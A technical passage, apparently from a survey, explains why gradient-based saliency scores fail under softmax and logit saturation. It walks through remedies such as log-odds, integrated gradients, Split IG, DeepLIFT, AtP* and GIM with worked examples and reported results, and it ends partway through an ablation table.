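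There is also evidence that the shared part of the logits is not arbitrary in practice. In *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits. Adding g to every logit raises this quantity by g without changing the probabilities, so it cannot be calculated from them. An image classifier gave two images top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.998, but the quantity was 32.49 for the first and 14.08 for the second. The classifier was right about the first image but ranked the true class of the second only 27th.

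The quantity tended to be lower for harder images across the test set. Akhavan Attar and colleagues used it to adjust prediction sets, which are lists of labels that contain the true one with a chosen probability. With one standard method and a target probability of 99%, the average list shrank from 25.8 labels to 22.9. So the shared part can indicate how familiar an input is to the model. This has a drawback for saliency, because a token can get a high score on the logit for making the text look more familiar, even if it does not favour the target over any other class.

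The two images also show why "saturated logit" is an imprecise term when a model is confident. At such high probabilities, the top logit almost equals the quantity the researchers measured, so the two top logits differ by about 18 while the probabilities differ by 0.002. The softmax has saturated, but the logit can keep rising as steeply as before. The logit itself can also flatten, as the image classifier in the next section shows, and then differentiating the logit instead of the probability no longer helps.

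### Comparing the target with its rivals

Subtracting one logit from another removes both the softmax factor and the shared function g. The contrastive score in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* subtracts the logit of a foil r, the alternative token, from the logit of the target t. This difference equals log(pₜ / pᵣ), so it depends only on the probabilities. The logarithm is essential because the difference between the probabilities, pₜ − pᵣ, goes flat again as pₜ approaches one.

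Contrasts also remove effects shared only by the target and the foil. In "Can you stop the dog from", the word "from" makes every verb ending in "-ing" more likely, so it usually gets the highest score when "barking" is explained on its own. When the paper contrasts "barking" with "crying", "dog" stands out because dogs rarely cry. When it contrasts "barking" with "walking", "stop" stands out because people more often want to stop a dog from barking than from walking.

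The paper tests contrasts on twelve grammatical patterns with the language models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion). In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" rules out "herself". The test measures how well the scores agree with simple rules that pick out such words. Overall, the contrastive versions of three methods, including the gradient norm, agreed with the rules better than the plain versions, which did not always beat random scores. The gain tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

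This is evidence for subtracting a rival, but it is little evidence about saturation, since the plain gradient norm can also use the logit. The rules also record what a grammarian would look at, and a model may rely on something else. The gradient norm was worse than the other methods at ranking the deciding word near the top. Because of this and its lack of direction, the researchers left both of its versions out of their user study.

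A contrast requires someone to choose the foil, and in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens the choice may not be obvious. The log-odds avoid it by comparing the target with all its rivals at once. Their gradient b is the average of the contrastive gradients for every possible foil, weighted by how likely each foil is:

b = Σ wₖ (∇zₜ − ∇zₖ)

Averaging contrastive gradients over rivals can hide a token's influence. If two rivals are equally likely, and a token's contrastive gradient is (1, 0) for one and (−1, 0) for the other, the gradient's norm is 1 in each comparison, but the average, b, is zero. A small step that helps the target against one rival hurts it equally against the other.

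The best evidence for the log-odds comes from *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a different problem, how to find which training documents taught a language model a given fact. Methods for this task typically compare the loss gradient on a question with the loss gradient on each document. These gradients are taken with respect to the model's parameters, but the gradient of the log-probability is still 1 − p times the gradient of the log-odds.

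The factor 1 − p does more harm here than in a saliency map. A saliency map explains one prediction, so all its tokens share the same value of 1 − p. A training document contains a separate prediction for each token, each with its own value of 1 − p, and the method adds up the results. Once the model has learned a fact, it confidently predicts the tokens that state the fact, so those tokens contribute almost nothing to the document's total. An average over many inputs fails in the same way.

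To test the remedy, Yu and colleagues taught a four-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the value that a made-up function always returns, so that they knew which documents were responsible. In one example, the usual loss ranked the right document 582nd out of 1,000, and switching to the log-odds moved it to first place. They also tried scoring each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them. In a setting with 50 documents per fact and many misleading ones, the simplest gradient method found the following shares of the right documents:

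| Tokens counted | Usual loss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 35% |
| Top ten | 30% | 100% |

Across several methods and data sets, the two changes together improved the share by 35 to 72 percentage points. Using log-odds also improved results for every method tested on an existing benchmark. TRAK, an older attribution method, already used log-odds in an intermediate step but then applied a correction that largely restored the usual weighting. Dropping the correction improved its results.

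These experiments show that the factor can ruin comparisons between predictions and that removing it can fix them. They do not show that log-odds improve a saliency map of a single prediction, where log-odds and probability rank the tokens identically. The case for log-odds is strongest when a user wants to average scores over a data set or apply one threshold to many inputs. Even then, the scores are not fully comparable, because b can be longer for one input than for another for reasons unrelated to confidence.

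Log-odds also avoid the rounding problem if the software calculates them as the target's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the other tokens' logits, because this formula does not use 1 − p. Dividing the usual gradient by 1 − p does not work, because rounding has already removed the target's term.

The options differ as follows.

| Output | Gradient | Vanishes as pₜ approaches one | Changes if g is added to all logits |
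|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | pₜ(1 − pₜ) b | yes | no |
| Log-probability | (1 − pₜ) b | yes | no |
| Target's logit | ∇zₜ | no | yes |
| Target's logit minus a foil's | ∇zₜ − ∇zᵣ | no | no |
| Log-odds | b | no | no |

### Logits with a built-in ceiling

In some language models the phrase "saturated logit" is literally true, because the designers limit how large a logit can become. A common way to do this is soft-capping, which replaces each raw logit z with

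c · tanh(z / c)

before the softmax. The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so the capped logit stays between −c and c. Its slope is 1 − tanh²(z / c). With a cap of 30, the slope falls as the raw logit grows:

| Raw logit | Capped logit | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 22.8 | 0.42 |
| 60 | 28.9 | 0.07 |
| 90 | 29.9 | 0.01 |

If the target's raw logit is 60, the gradient of its capped logit is only 7% as long as the gradient of the raw one, so differentiating the logit instead of the probability no longer avoids saturation. The cap shrinks every input token's gradient by the same factor, so it doesn't change how the tokens rank by gradient norm for the target's logit.

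Contrasts and log-odds lose this protection, because the cap's slope differs between logits. For the two tokens in the rounding example, with a single rival whose raw logit is 10, the difference between the capped logits has the gradient 0.07 ∇zₜ − 0.90 ∇zᵣ. Its length is about 0.28 for the first token and about 1.58 for the second, compared with 4 and 1 without the cap, so the ranking reverses again. Near this input, the capped model does respond more to the second token, mostly through the rival's logit, so this reversal, unlike the earlier one, is not a numerical error.

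The cap does not prevent softmax saturation either. The two capped logits in this example still differ by about 19, so the rival's probability is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁹. The gradient of the target's probability includes both the softmax factor and the slopes of the caps.

A user could recover the larger gradient by differentiating the target's raw logit, before the cap. Soft-capping also weakens the objection to raw logits, because adding the same amount to all of them changes the probabilities. Adding 30 to both raw logits in the example raises them to 90 and 40 and shrinks the gap between the capped values from about 19 to less than 4. But the raw logit still leaves out the competing tokens, and its gradient overstates how far a small change to the input can move the capped output.

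## An image classifier whose logits flatten before the softmax

A logit can level off even when no cap limits it. Take a model with one input number and the output

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

an example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993. The slope is 5 exp(−5x), which falls from 5 at the start to about 0.034 at x = 1. A gradient score taken at x = 1 is therefore 0.034, although the input accounts for the whole 0.993. If this output is a logit, the flat stretch comes before any softmax. This is logit flattening: the logit itself stops changing as the input moves further from the baseline.

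### Dimming a photograph

Evidence that real networks behave this way goes back to *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), in which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan studied GoogleNet, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. They scored each pixel by an L1 gradient norm, the sum of the absolute derivatives of the top class's probability with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values.

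The network labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network relied on the background, the researchers blacked out parts of those regions. The label stayed the same and its probability rose slightly, to 0.9966. The high-gradient pixels in the altered photograph still lay mostly off the camera.

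The network did not need the blacked-out regions, but it may still have been sensitive to small changes in them. Softmax saturation cannot explain why the highlights missed the camera, because it shrinks every pixel's gradient by the same factor.

Sundararajan and colleagues then took thirty random photographs and multiplied each one's pixel values by a number α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). They plotted the probability of the class that the network gave to the original. Every curve flattened as α grew, most by about α = 0.2. Some of the photographs had final probabilities well below one, so the upper limit on probabilities cannot explain why their curves flattened. The logits also flattened as α grew.

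Activity in the network's inner layers also flattened. In the deepest layer the researchers plotted, which has 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the activity for the dimmed photograph and for the original was below 0.01 once α passed 0.6. They suggest that gradients for important features flatten only after the network has learned those features well, so a flat output need not mean a badly trained model. Redundant evidence can also flatten an output (see the next section).

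A second photograph lets us separate the two kinds of saturation. The Unofficial Google Data Science blog post *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes an image that the network labelled "fireboat" with a probability of 0.999961. Gradient times input, summed over all pixels, came to only 0.000046. The sum is this small mostly because of the softmax factor p(1 − p), which is about 0.000039 here. Dividing by that factor gives 1.2, the first-order estimate of how far the log-odds would fall if the photograph went black. The log-odds actually fall from about 10.2 to below zero, since the probability for a black image is close to zero. Even without the softmax factor, the estimate is less than an eighth of the true change.

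### Integrated gradients

If the output rises mostly at low brightness, as the dimming curves show, one remedy is to take gradients there too. Sundararajan and colleagues found that, in the gradients of the dimmed camera photographs, the camera's pixels scored highest at low α, while the region above the camera gained importance as α rose. They combined the gradients into a single score per pixel, called integrated gradients. For an input x, the calculation is as follows.

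1. Choose a baseline x′, such as a black image.
2. Mark m evenly spaced points on the straight line from x′ to x. Point number k is x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), so the last point is x itself.
3. Compute the gradient of the output at each point, and average the m gradients.
4. Multiply each entry of the average by the difference between the input and the baseline in that entry.

As m grows, the average becomes an integral, and the score of input number i is

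IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

In a text model, a token's score is the sum of the signed scores of all the numbers in its embedding.

The scores add up to the change in the output between the baseline and the input. To prove this, write h(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at the point a fraction α of the way along the line. By the chain rule, its slope is

h′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∂f/∂xᵢ

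with the derivatives taken at that point. Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of the scores. Integrating the left-hand side gives h(1) − h(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). The two must be equal:

Σ IGᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

For the opening function, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the score is the integral of 5 exp(−5α) from 0 to 1, which is 1 − exp(−5), or 0.993. That is the whole change in the output. A computer can only approximate the integral, and the result depends on the number of steps:

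| Steps | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.034 |
| 10 | 0.766 |
| 50 | 0.944 |
| 300 | 0.985 |

With one step and a zero baseline, the method reduces to gradient times input. Each further step requires another forward and backward pass. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the right total, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. They advise users to check the sum and add steps if it is not close enough.

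A correct sum does not show that the method has divided the total correctly. The same proof works for any smooth path from the baseline to the input, and different paths can give different scores. The 2017 paper gives the example of min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients assigns x₁ the whole change of 1 and x₂ nothing. Raising the numbers one at a time and averaging the scores over both orders gives each 0.5. The researchers call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

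"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" recommends zero embeddings as the baseline for text, on the grounds that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings. This partly answers the objection that nobody knows what the zero vector represents, but the answer is weaker for models like ModernBERT, which discard most of the information in an embedding's length.

### Early tests on images and text

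Sundararajan and colleagues compared integrated gradients with the plain gradient norm on 150 random photographs. They blacked out the 5,000 highest-scoring pixels under each method, about a tenth of each photograph, in batches of 100, and tracked the average fall in the top class's probability. Blacking out the pixels chosen by integrated gradients caused the larger fall.

They acknowledge the usual objection to ablation, that the altered photographs are unnatural. Integrated gradients also differs from the gradient norm in two ways, since it averages along a path and multiplies by the pixel values. Multiplying favours bright pixels, which blacking out changes most, so some of the advantage may be unrelated to flattening.

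In a second test, they used 100 photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the objects. Integrated gradients put a larger share of its scores inside the box in 82 of them, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. This comparison does not use blacked-out pixels, but it assumes that the network relied on the object and not its surroundings. The researchers chose photographs where covering the box greatly reduced the class's probability, which makes the assumption more plausible.

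They also tested a small language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of news text. They took 20 passages, scaled the embeddings of the first ten words by α, and tracked the probability of the next word. All but one of the curves started near zero, varied in the middle and flattened near α = 1. In one example, the model gave "than" a probability of 0.5307 after "the shareholders claimed more".

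| Word | Integrated gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| the | −0.1814 | 0.0007 |
| shareholders | −0.1363 | −0.0021 |
| claimed | 0.1890 | 0.0054 |
| more | 0.6609 | −0.0009 |

The gradient scores have signs, so they are presumably gradient times input rather than norms. "Claimed" has the highest score and "more" has a slightly negative one, although "than" often follows "more". With integrated gradients, "more" has the highest score by a wide margin, and the scores add up to 0.5322, close to the probability being explained.

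The example is useful because the softmax cannot have caused the tiny gradients. At a probability of 0.5307, the factor p(1 − p) is 0.249, almost its maximum of 0.25. The log-odds themselves must have flattened as the embeddings grew. The example is weak evidence for integrated gradients, though, because it is only one sentence and the standard of success is that the scores look sensible to a reader.

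### Most of the score can come from the flat part

The usual argument for integrated gradients is that it captures the part of the path where the output rises. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, using 2,500 photographs and three image classifiers. They differentiated the logit of the labelled class, so the softmax did not affect the gradients.

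For each photograph, they split the integral at the first point on the path where the logit had completed 90% of its total rise. The left integral covers the path before that point, and the right integral covers the rest. The sum property applies to each part separately, so the left scores add up to 90% of the change in the logit and the right scores to 10%.

One might expect the right integral to matter little. To compare the two parts, the researchers divided the L2 norm of all the right scores by the L2 norm of all the left scores:

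| Network | Average position of the 90% point | Right-to-left ratio, split at 90% | Right-to-left ratio, split at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.7 | 0.8 |

In Inception-v3, the stretch covering the last 10% of the logit's rise had about 2.5 times the weight of the rest. Even the stretch covering the last 1% outweighed the other 99%.

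The sum and the norm can differ this much because positive and negative scores cancel in a sum but not in a norm. If two pixels have scores of 5 and −5, the scores sum to zero, but their norm is about 7. Miglani and colleagues found that the norm of the gradient spiked where the logit rose and then fell, but stayed well above zero where the logit was nearly constant. In Inception-v3, this flat stretch covered 72% of the path on average, so its smaller gradients added up over a longer distance.

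The two parts also highlighted different pixels. In Inception-v3, the cosine similarity between the left and right scores was 0.26, compared with 0.88 between the right scores and the full integral. Integrated gradients for this network therefore mostly reflect the flat stretch.

The researchers tested which scores better reflect the network's behaviour by removing pixels in steps of 10%, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up. They then measured the area between the two resulting curves. The area is zero if removing the top pixels has the same effect as removing the bottom ones, and a larger area is better.

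| Network | Left integral | Full integral | Right integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 | 0.249 | 0.157 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 | 0.146 | 0.088 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.081 |

The left integral did best in every network and the right integral worst. The right integral still did well enough to show that gradients from the flat stretch contain some information about which pixels matter. Its scores were also less stable. When the researchers added slight noise to the photographs, the right scores of Inception-v3 changed by up to 67% of their original size, compared with 53% for the left scores.

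Split IG fixes this by keeping the left integral and dropping the right one. It adds little computation, since the method already evaluates the outputs along the path. However, the scores add up to 90% of the change in the logit instead of all of it, and someone has to choose the threshold. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output and the gradients along the path first, and to compare the two sets of scores if the flat part contributes heavily.

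Using the probability instead of the logit can also reduce the weight of the flat part of the path, because it multiplies each gradient by p(1 − p), which varies along the path. If the probability is close to one throughout the flat part, this factor shrinks the gradients there relative to those from the rise. But if the output levels off at a probability of 0.5, the factor is at its maximum on the flat part and does not reduce its weight.

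### A flat path with a large gradient

The opening example makes it look as though a flat logit must have a small gradient. That holds only because the model has one input number, so there is only one direction in which to move. With two, consider

f = 10(x₁ − x₂)

on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two numbers are equal all the way along, so the output stays at zero and the path is perfectly flat. But the gradient is (10, −10) everywhere, and its norm is about 14.

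The slope along the path is the dot product of the gradient with x − x′, which is 10 − 10 = 0 here because the gradient is perpendicular to the path. The output can therefore be flat along the path even when the gradient norm, which measures the largest response in any direction, is not zero. *IG2* (2024), which proposes a different path, reaches a similar conclusion, that the gradient and the path point in dissimilar directions on saturated stretches.

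Perpendicular gradients arise easily in an image model. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and dimming it moves the input along a single direction in a space with that many dimensions. A gradient pointing in a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.003 with the path. A classifier should also be insensitive to dimming, since a dim photograph of a camera still shows a camera. Such a network can still be very sensitive to the contrast between neighbouring pixels.

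The earlier "fireboat" estimate is a dot product of the gradient with the photograph, so even after correction for the softmax, it shows only that the log-odds had flattened in the dimming direction. Their gradient could still have been large. The gradient norms for the camera photograph did fall nearly to zero at full brightness, but those were gradients of a probability, and the softmax factor is about 40 times smaller at a probability of 0.9938 than at 0.5. When Miglani and colleagues removed the softmax, the gradients on the flat stretch remained substantial.

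A third input number shows how the flattening can distort a ranking without making the scores small. Let

f = 10(x₁ − x₂) + 100(1 − exp(−5x₃))

with a baseline of (0, 0, 0) and an input of (1, 1, 1).

| Input number | Gradient norm | Integrated gradients | Fall in output if set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| x₂ | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| x₃ | 3.4 | 99.3 | 99.3 |

The third number accounts for the entire net change in the output, but its gradient norm is about a third of the others'. The whole gradient still has a length of about 14.5, so a user cannot detect the problem from the size of the scores.

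Remedies for softmax saturation, such as dividing the scores by their total or switching to the log-odds, do not help when the logit itself has flattened, because the gradient at the input no longer contains the missing information. Recovering that information requires larger changes to the input, either by moving it along a path or by removing features.

### Is it right to ignore flat stretches?

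Later work supports giving the flat part of the path less weight, at least for photographs. In *Integrated Decision Gradients*, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023) tested Split IG on 5,000 photographs and three networks, using four measures that add or remove pixels in the order of their scores. The left integral beat the full one in all twelve comparisons. Their method, which multiplies each gradient along the path by the slope of the logit at that point, beat both in all twelve. On ResNet-101, the average probability that remained while they deleted the highest-scoring pixels was 0.181 for the full integral, 0.148 for the left integral and 0.108 for their method (lower is better).

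With slope weighting, the scores no longer have to sum to the change in output. Walker and colleagues claim that they still do when the output never decreases along the path, but the opening function is a counterexample. Its slope is squared in the integral, so the score is the integral of 25 exp(−10α), or about 2.5, while the output changes by only 0.993. The scores can still rank pixels well, but they are no longer in the units of the output.

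*IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) instead divides the output's change on each small segment of the path among the input numbers in proportion to their squared gradients. Flat segments then contribute nothing, and the scores do add up to the total change. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared IDGI with ordinary integrated gradients on six more image classifiers, three of them transformers, using three measures. IDGI did better in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

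But squaring the gradients discards their signs, so each input number's score takes the sign of the output's overall change over the segment, whether that input raised or lowered the output. In the three-word sentiment model described earlier, the output falls from 0 to −1 along the path from zero embeddings, and all three words have the same gradient. The method would give "great", "terrible" and "the" the same score, −1/3, although they contribute 3, −4 and 0, which are the scores ordinary integrated gradients gives.

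The function f = 10(x₁ − x₂) is harder for these repairs to handle. Slope weighting and squared-gradient weighting both give each input a score of zero because the output never changes along the path. Split IG has nowhere to place its threshold because the output never rises. But setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 10, and setting x₂ to zero raises it by 10, which matches the scores from ordinary integrated gradients. The path is flat because these two effects cancel, so ignoring the flat stretch leaves out both.

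Whether to ignore a flat stretch therefore depends on why its scores cancel. The tests suggest that much of the cancellation in photographs comes from noise, but in a review containing both "great" and "terrible", it may come from the words that matter most. We can't tell from the image tests how often that happens in text, and Miglani and colleagues leave tasks other than image classification to future work. The experiments with planted shortcuts, described later, test ordinary integrated gradients on BERT.

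## Redundant evidence and saturated attention inside the network

An output can also go flat because the input holds more evidence than the model needs. Take two inputs that each count as full evidence, and an output that cannot exceed one:

y = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

At the input (1, 1), the sum is 2 and the output is 1. A small change to either input leaves the sum above 1, so both gradients are zero. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes this function to show a weakness shared by gradients and methods that remove inputs one at a time.

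| x₁ | x₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Integrated gradients from a zero baseline assign 0.5 to each input, because the output's slope with respect to each input is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second.

The same thing can happen in text. Suppose a prompt reads "The meeting is on Tuesday. Please keep Tuesday afternoon free. The meeting is on", and either of the first two sentences is enough for the model to predict "Tuesday". If the output depends on the two sentences as y depends on its inputs, every token in both has a gradient norm of zero. Deleting only one of the sentences also leaves the output unchanged. A user could conclude from both tests that neither sentence mattered, although the model could not reliably predict the day without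 at least one of them.

The second derivatives at (1, 1) are also all zero, the limitation that Baehrens and colleagues conceded for flat regions. Real networks are usually smoother, but smoothness hardly helps. The function 1 − exp(−5(x₁ + x₂)) falls from almost 1 to 0 when both inputs are removed, but an estimate from its first and second derivatives at (1, 1) predicts a fall of only 0.003. The same problem limits what HETA, a method covered in the section on long prompts, can recover from second derivatives.

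### What removing one token at a time misses

A score of zero correctly indicates that the output would not change without this one sentence, but it is wrong as a measure of whether the prediction relies on that sentence. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) borrows an analogy from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who works on causation. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would have killed him. Stopping only one soldier would not save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time makes both look innocent, and only stopping both shows that they were responsible.

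Removing tokens in pairs would reveal the two mentions of Tuesday, but a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and a third mention would require triples. It takes less computation to remove random sets of tokens, as LIME does, and compare the average output with and without each token. If each input in the example is removed half the time, removing x₁ lowers the output by 1 when x₂ is also missing and by 0 otherwise, so its average effect is 0.5. But if each input is removed only 1% of the time, the average effect falls to 0.01, and the redundancy is almost invisible again.

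Recomputing the scores after each removal, as Madsen and colleagues did in their masking test, also helps, because once one mention of Tuesday is removed, the other becomes essential and its score rises sharply. Until then both mentions score zero, so the procedure first removes tokens with higher scores, even those with only a slight effect.

### Differences instead of slopes

Shrikumar and colleagues propose DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activity on the input with its activity on a reference input, which serves as a baseline. The method works backwards from the output, as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but it replaces the slope of each neuron's response at the actual input with the change in the neuron's output from the reference, divided by the change in its input.

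The network in the two-input example computes u = 1 − x₁ − x₂, then h = max(0, u), then y = 1 − h.

| Quantity | At the reference (0, 0) | At the input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The slope of h is zero at u = −1, which blocks the gradient. DeepLIFT replaces that slope with the change in h divided by the change in u, −1 / −2 = 0.5. The steps from x₁ to u and from h to y each multiply by −1, so the multiplier for x₁ is 0.5. Its score is this multiplier times the change in x₁, which is 1, so the score is also 0.5. As with integrated gradients, the scores add up to the change in the output, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass.

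This version of the method, called the Rescale rule, has trouble with min(x₁, x₂). At (1, 3) it assigns the whole output to x₁, as integrated gradients do. A second version, RevealCancel, splits the change in each neuron's input into a positive and a negative part. It measures each part's effect on the neuron's output with and without the other part, then averages the two results. In this example, it assigns 0.5 to each input.

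Shrikumar and colleagues tested the method on a network that reads handwritten digits with 99.2% accuracy. They used each method's scores to choose up to 157 pixels, a fifth of the image, whose removal should turn one digit into another. RevealCancel did best, and using the Rescale rule instead made the results worse. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which the researchers take as a sign that saturation is uncommon on these images. RevealCancel's advantage therefore probably came from separating positive and negative effects, and it is weak evidence of whether the method repairs saturation.

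A second test more closely resembles a prompt with repeated phrases. The researchers generated DNA sequences 200 letters long and inserted up to three copies of each of two short patterns that particular proteins bind to. One of the network's tasks was to detect whether both patterns were present, and on that task gradient times input, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule occasionally missed one of them. Using RevealCancel in the network's last hidden layer fixed this. When a sequence contained several copies of a pattern, the method divided the credit among them.

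The Rescale rule covers functions with a single input. The softmax in a language model's attention layers takes many inputs and can saturate in ways that single-input functions don't.

### How attention blocks a gradient

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another. At each token, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector of each token the head can attend to. These dot products are the attention scores. A softmax turns them into attention weights that sum to one, and the head's output is the weighted average of the tokens' value vectors.

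The slope of a token's attention weight a with respect to the token's own score is a(1 − a), the same factor that shrinks the gradient of a confident output probability. At a weight of 0.999, the slope is about 0.001. A head that puts nearly all its attention weight on one token therefore passes almost no gradient through its attention scores.

Saturation is a worse problem here than at the output, where it scales every token's gradient by the same factor and so preserves their ranking. Inside the network, saturated attention shrinks only the gradient through the queries and keys, so it can change the ranking. The gradient through the value vector is scaled by the attention weight a, so it remains and can even be at its largest when a is near 1.

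Suppose that in the prompt "Ann's cat is black. Ben's cat is white. Ann's cat is", a head at the last token copies the colour, and its score for "black" exceeds its score for "white" by 8. With only these two candidates, the weight on "black" is 0.9997, so the gradient reaches "black" through its value vector almost undiminished. But the last "Ann", which helps to determine the query, gets almost no gradient through the attention weights, because the slope of the weight on "black" with respect to the difference in scores is about 0.0003. If replacing this "Ann" with "Ben" moved the difference from 8 to −8, the weight on "black" would fall by 0.9993, while the first-order estimate of the fall would be 0.005.

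Single-token ablation works here because replacing that one name reveals its effect, but it fails, as the gradient does, with the two mentions of Tuesday.

### Recomputing the softmax

Researchers face this problem when they look for the components of a language model behind a behaviour. A standard test, activation patching, runs the model on two prompts, such as one asking which country Barcelona is in and one asking the same about Beijing. It then copies one component's activity from the second run into the first and measures how the output changes. Each component needs its own forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in a 70-billion-parameter model.

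Attribution patching (AtP) is a first-order approximation that multiplies the difference in a component's activity between two prompts by the gradient on the first prompt. It estimates the effect of every component with two forward passes and one backward pass.

Kramár and colleagues ranked the components of the open model Pythia-12B by AtP and by their true patching effects. AtP gave low ranks to many components with large effects, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these queries and keys changed the attention weights a great deal, as one would expect if saturation caused the errors.

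The improved method, AtP*, recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key instead of using the slope of the attention softmax. It then multiplies the exact change in the weights by the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. In the cat example, this changes the estimate from 0.005 to 0.9993. The extra work for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

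AtP* also addresses cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and if the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in either can make the estimate far too small. AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. This discards the sign to avoid missing a component.

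The researchers counted the forward passes each method needed to find the components with the largest effects, including the passes for checking its candidates. They tested Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters and report the results mainly as curves of these counts. Plain AtP beat every alternative they tried, and AtP* improved on it. On the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the softmax. For neurons, which do not feed directly into an attention softmax, they recommend plain AtP when averaging over many prompts.

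AtP* uses the effect of patching one component at a time as its ground truth, so it cannot detect redundancy. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two tokens with identical values. If patching removes one of them from the softmax, the other's weight rises from 0.5 to 1 and the head's output stays the same, so recomputing the softmax exactly gives an effect of zero for the removed token.

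### Flattening the softmax

Edin and colleagues call this effect attention self-repair, and they show why the gradient vanishes too. Write rⱼ for the attention score of token j, aⱼ for its weight, and gⱼ for the derivative of the model's output with respect to that weight. Applying the chain rule through the softmax gives

∂f/∂rⱼ = aⱼ Σ aₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

where the sum runs over the other tokens. The gradient is small if token j takes nearly all the attention, because the other weights aₖ are then tiny. It is also small if the tokens that share the attention have the same effect on the output, because the differences gⱼ − gₖ are then zero. In their example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and the values are 1, 1 and 0. The slope a(1 − a) is at its maximum of 0.25, so no weight is saturated, but the gradient is still zero for all three scores.

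Their method, GIM, leaves the forward pass alone and changes the backward pass in three ways.

1. It recomputes the attention weights from scores divided by 2, which makes them more even, and uses these weights in the formula above.
2. It treats the scale factor in each normalisation layer as a constant. Otherwise the layer amplifies the remaining signals when one signal shrinks, which hides part of that signal's contribution.
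3. It halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If an input of 3 is multiplied by 4 to give a query and by 5 to give a key, their product is 180, but gradient times input gives 360. (The researchers call this step "Gradient Norm", but it has nothing to do with gradient-norm scores.)

Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The gradient for the first token depends on the product of its weight and the third token's weight, and this product is 0.0045. The first change, dividing the scores by 2, raises the product to 0.030 because it gives the third token more weight. The third token's different value then has a larger effect on the gradient.

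On a benchmark for finding the connections in a model that produce a behaviour, GIM scored 2.13 on average, against 1.56 for the best version with integrated gradients, 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.27 for random scores. A method scores higher on this measure when its highest-scoring connections preserve the model's performance on their own. On a second measure, which uses absolute scores, GIM did about as well as the versions with integrated gradients. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage may come from distinguishing positive contributions from negative ones.

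They also scored input tokens in seven language models with one to nine billion parameters, on six data sets covering sentiment, hate speech, fact-checking and question answering. In one test, they removed the top-scoring tokens and measured how far the prediction fell. For the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the average fall over the six data sets was 0.35 for gradient times input, 0.32 for integrated gradients, 0.36 for DeepLIFT and 0.68 for GIM. It was 0.65 for AttnLRP, an older method and the source of the idea for the third change. The comparison did not include the gradient norm.

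The gain is large, but little of it comes from the change to attention. The researchers left out each change in turn. The table gives the average results of the same test for two of the models.

| Version of GIM | Llama 3.2, 1B | Qwen 2.5, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 0.68 | 0.70 |
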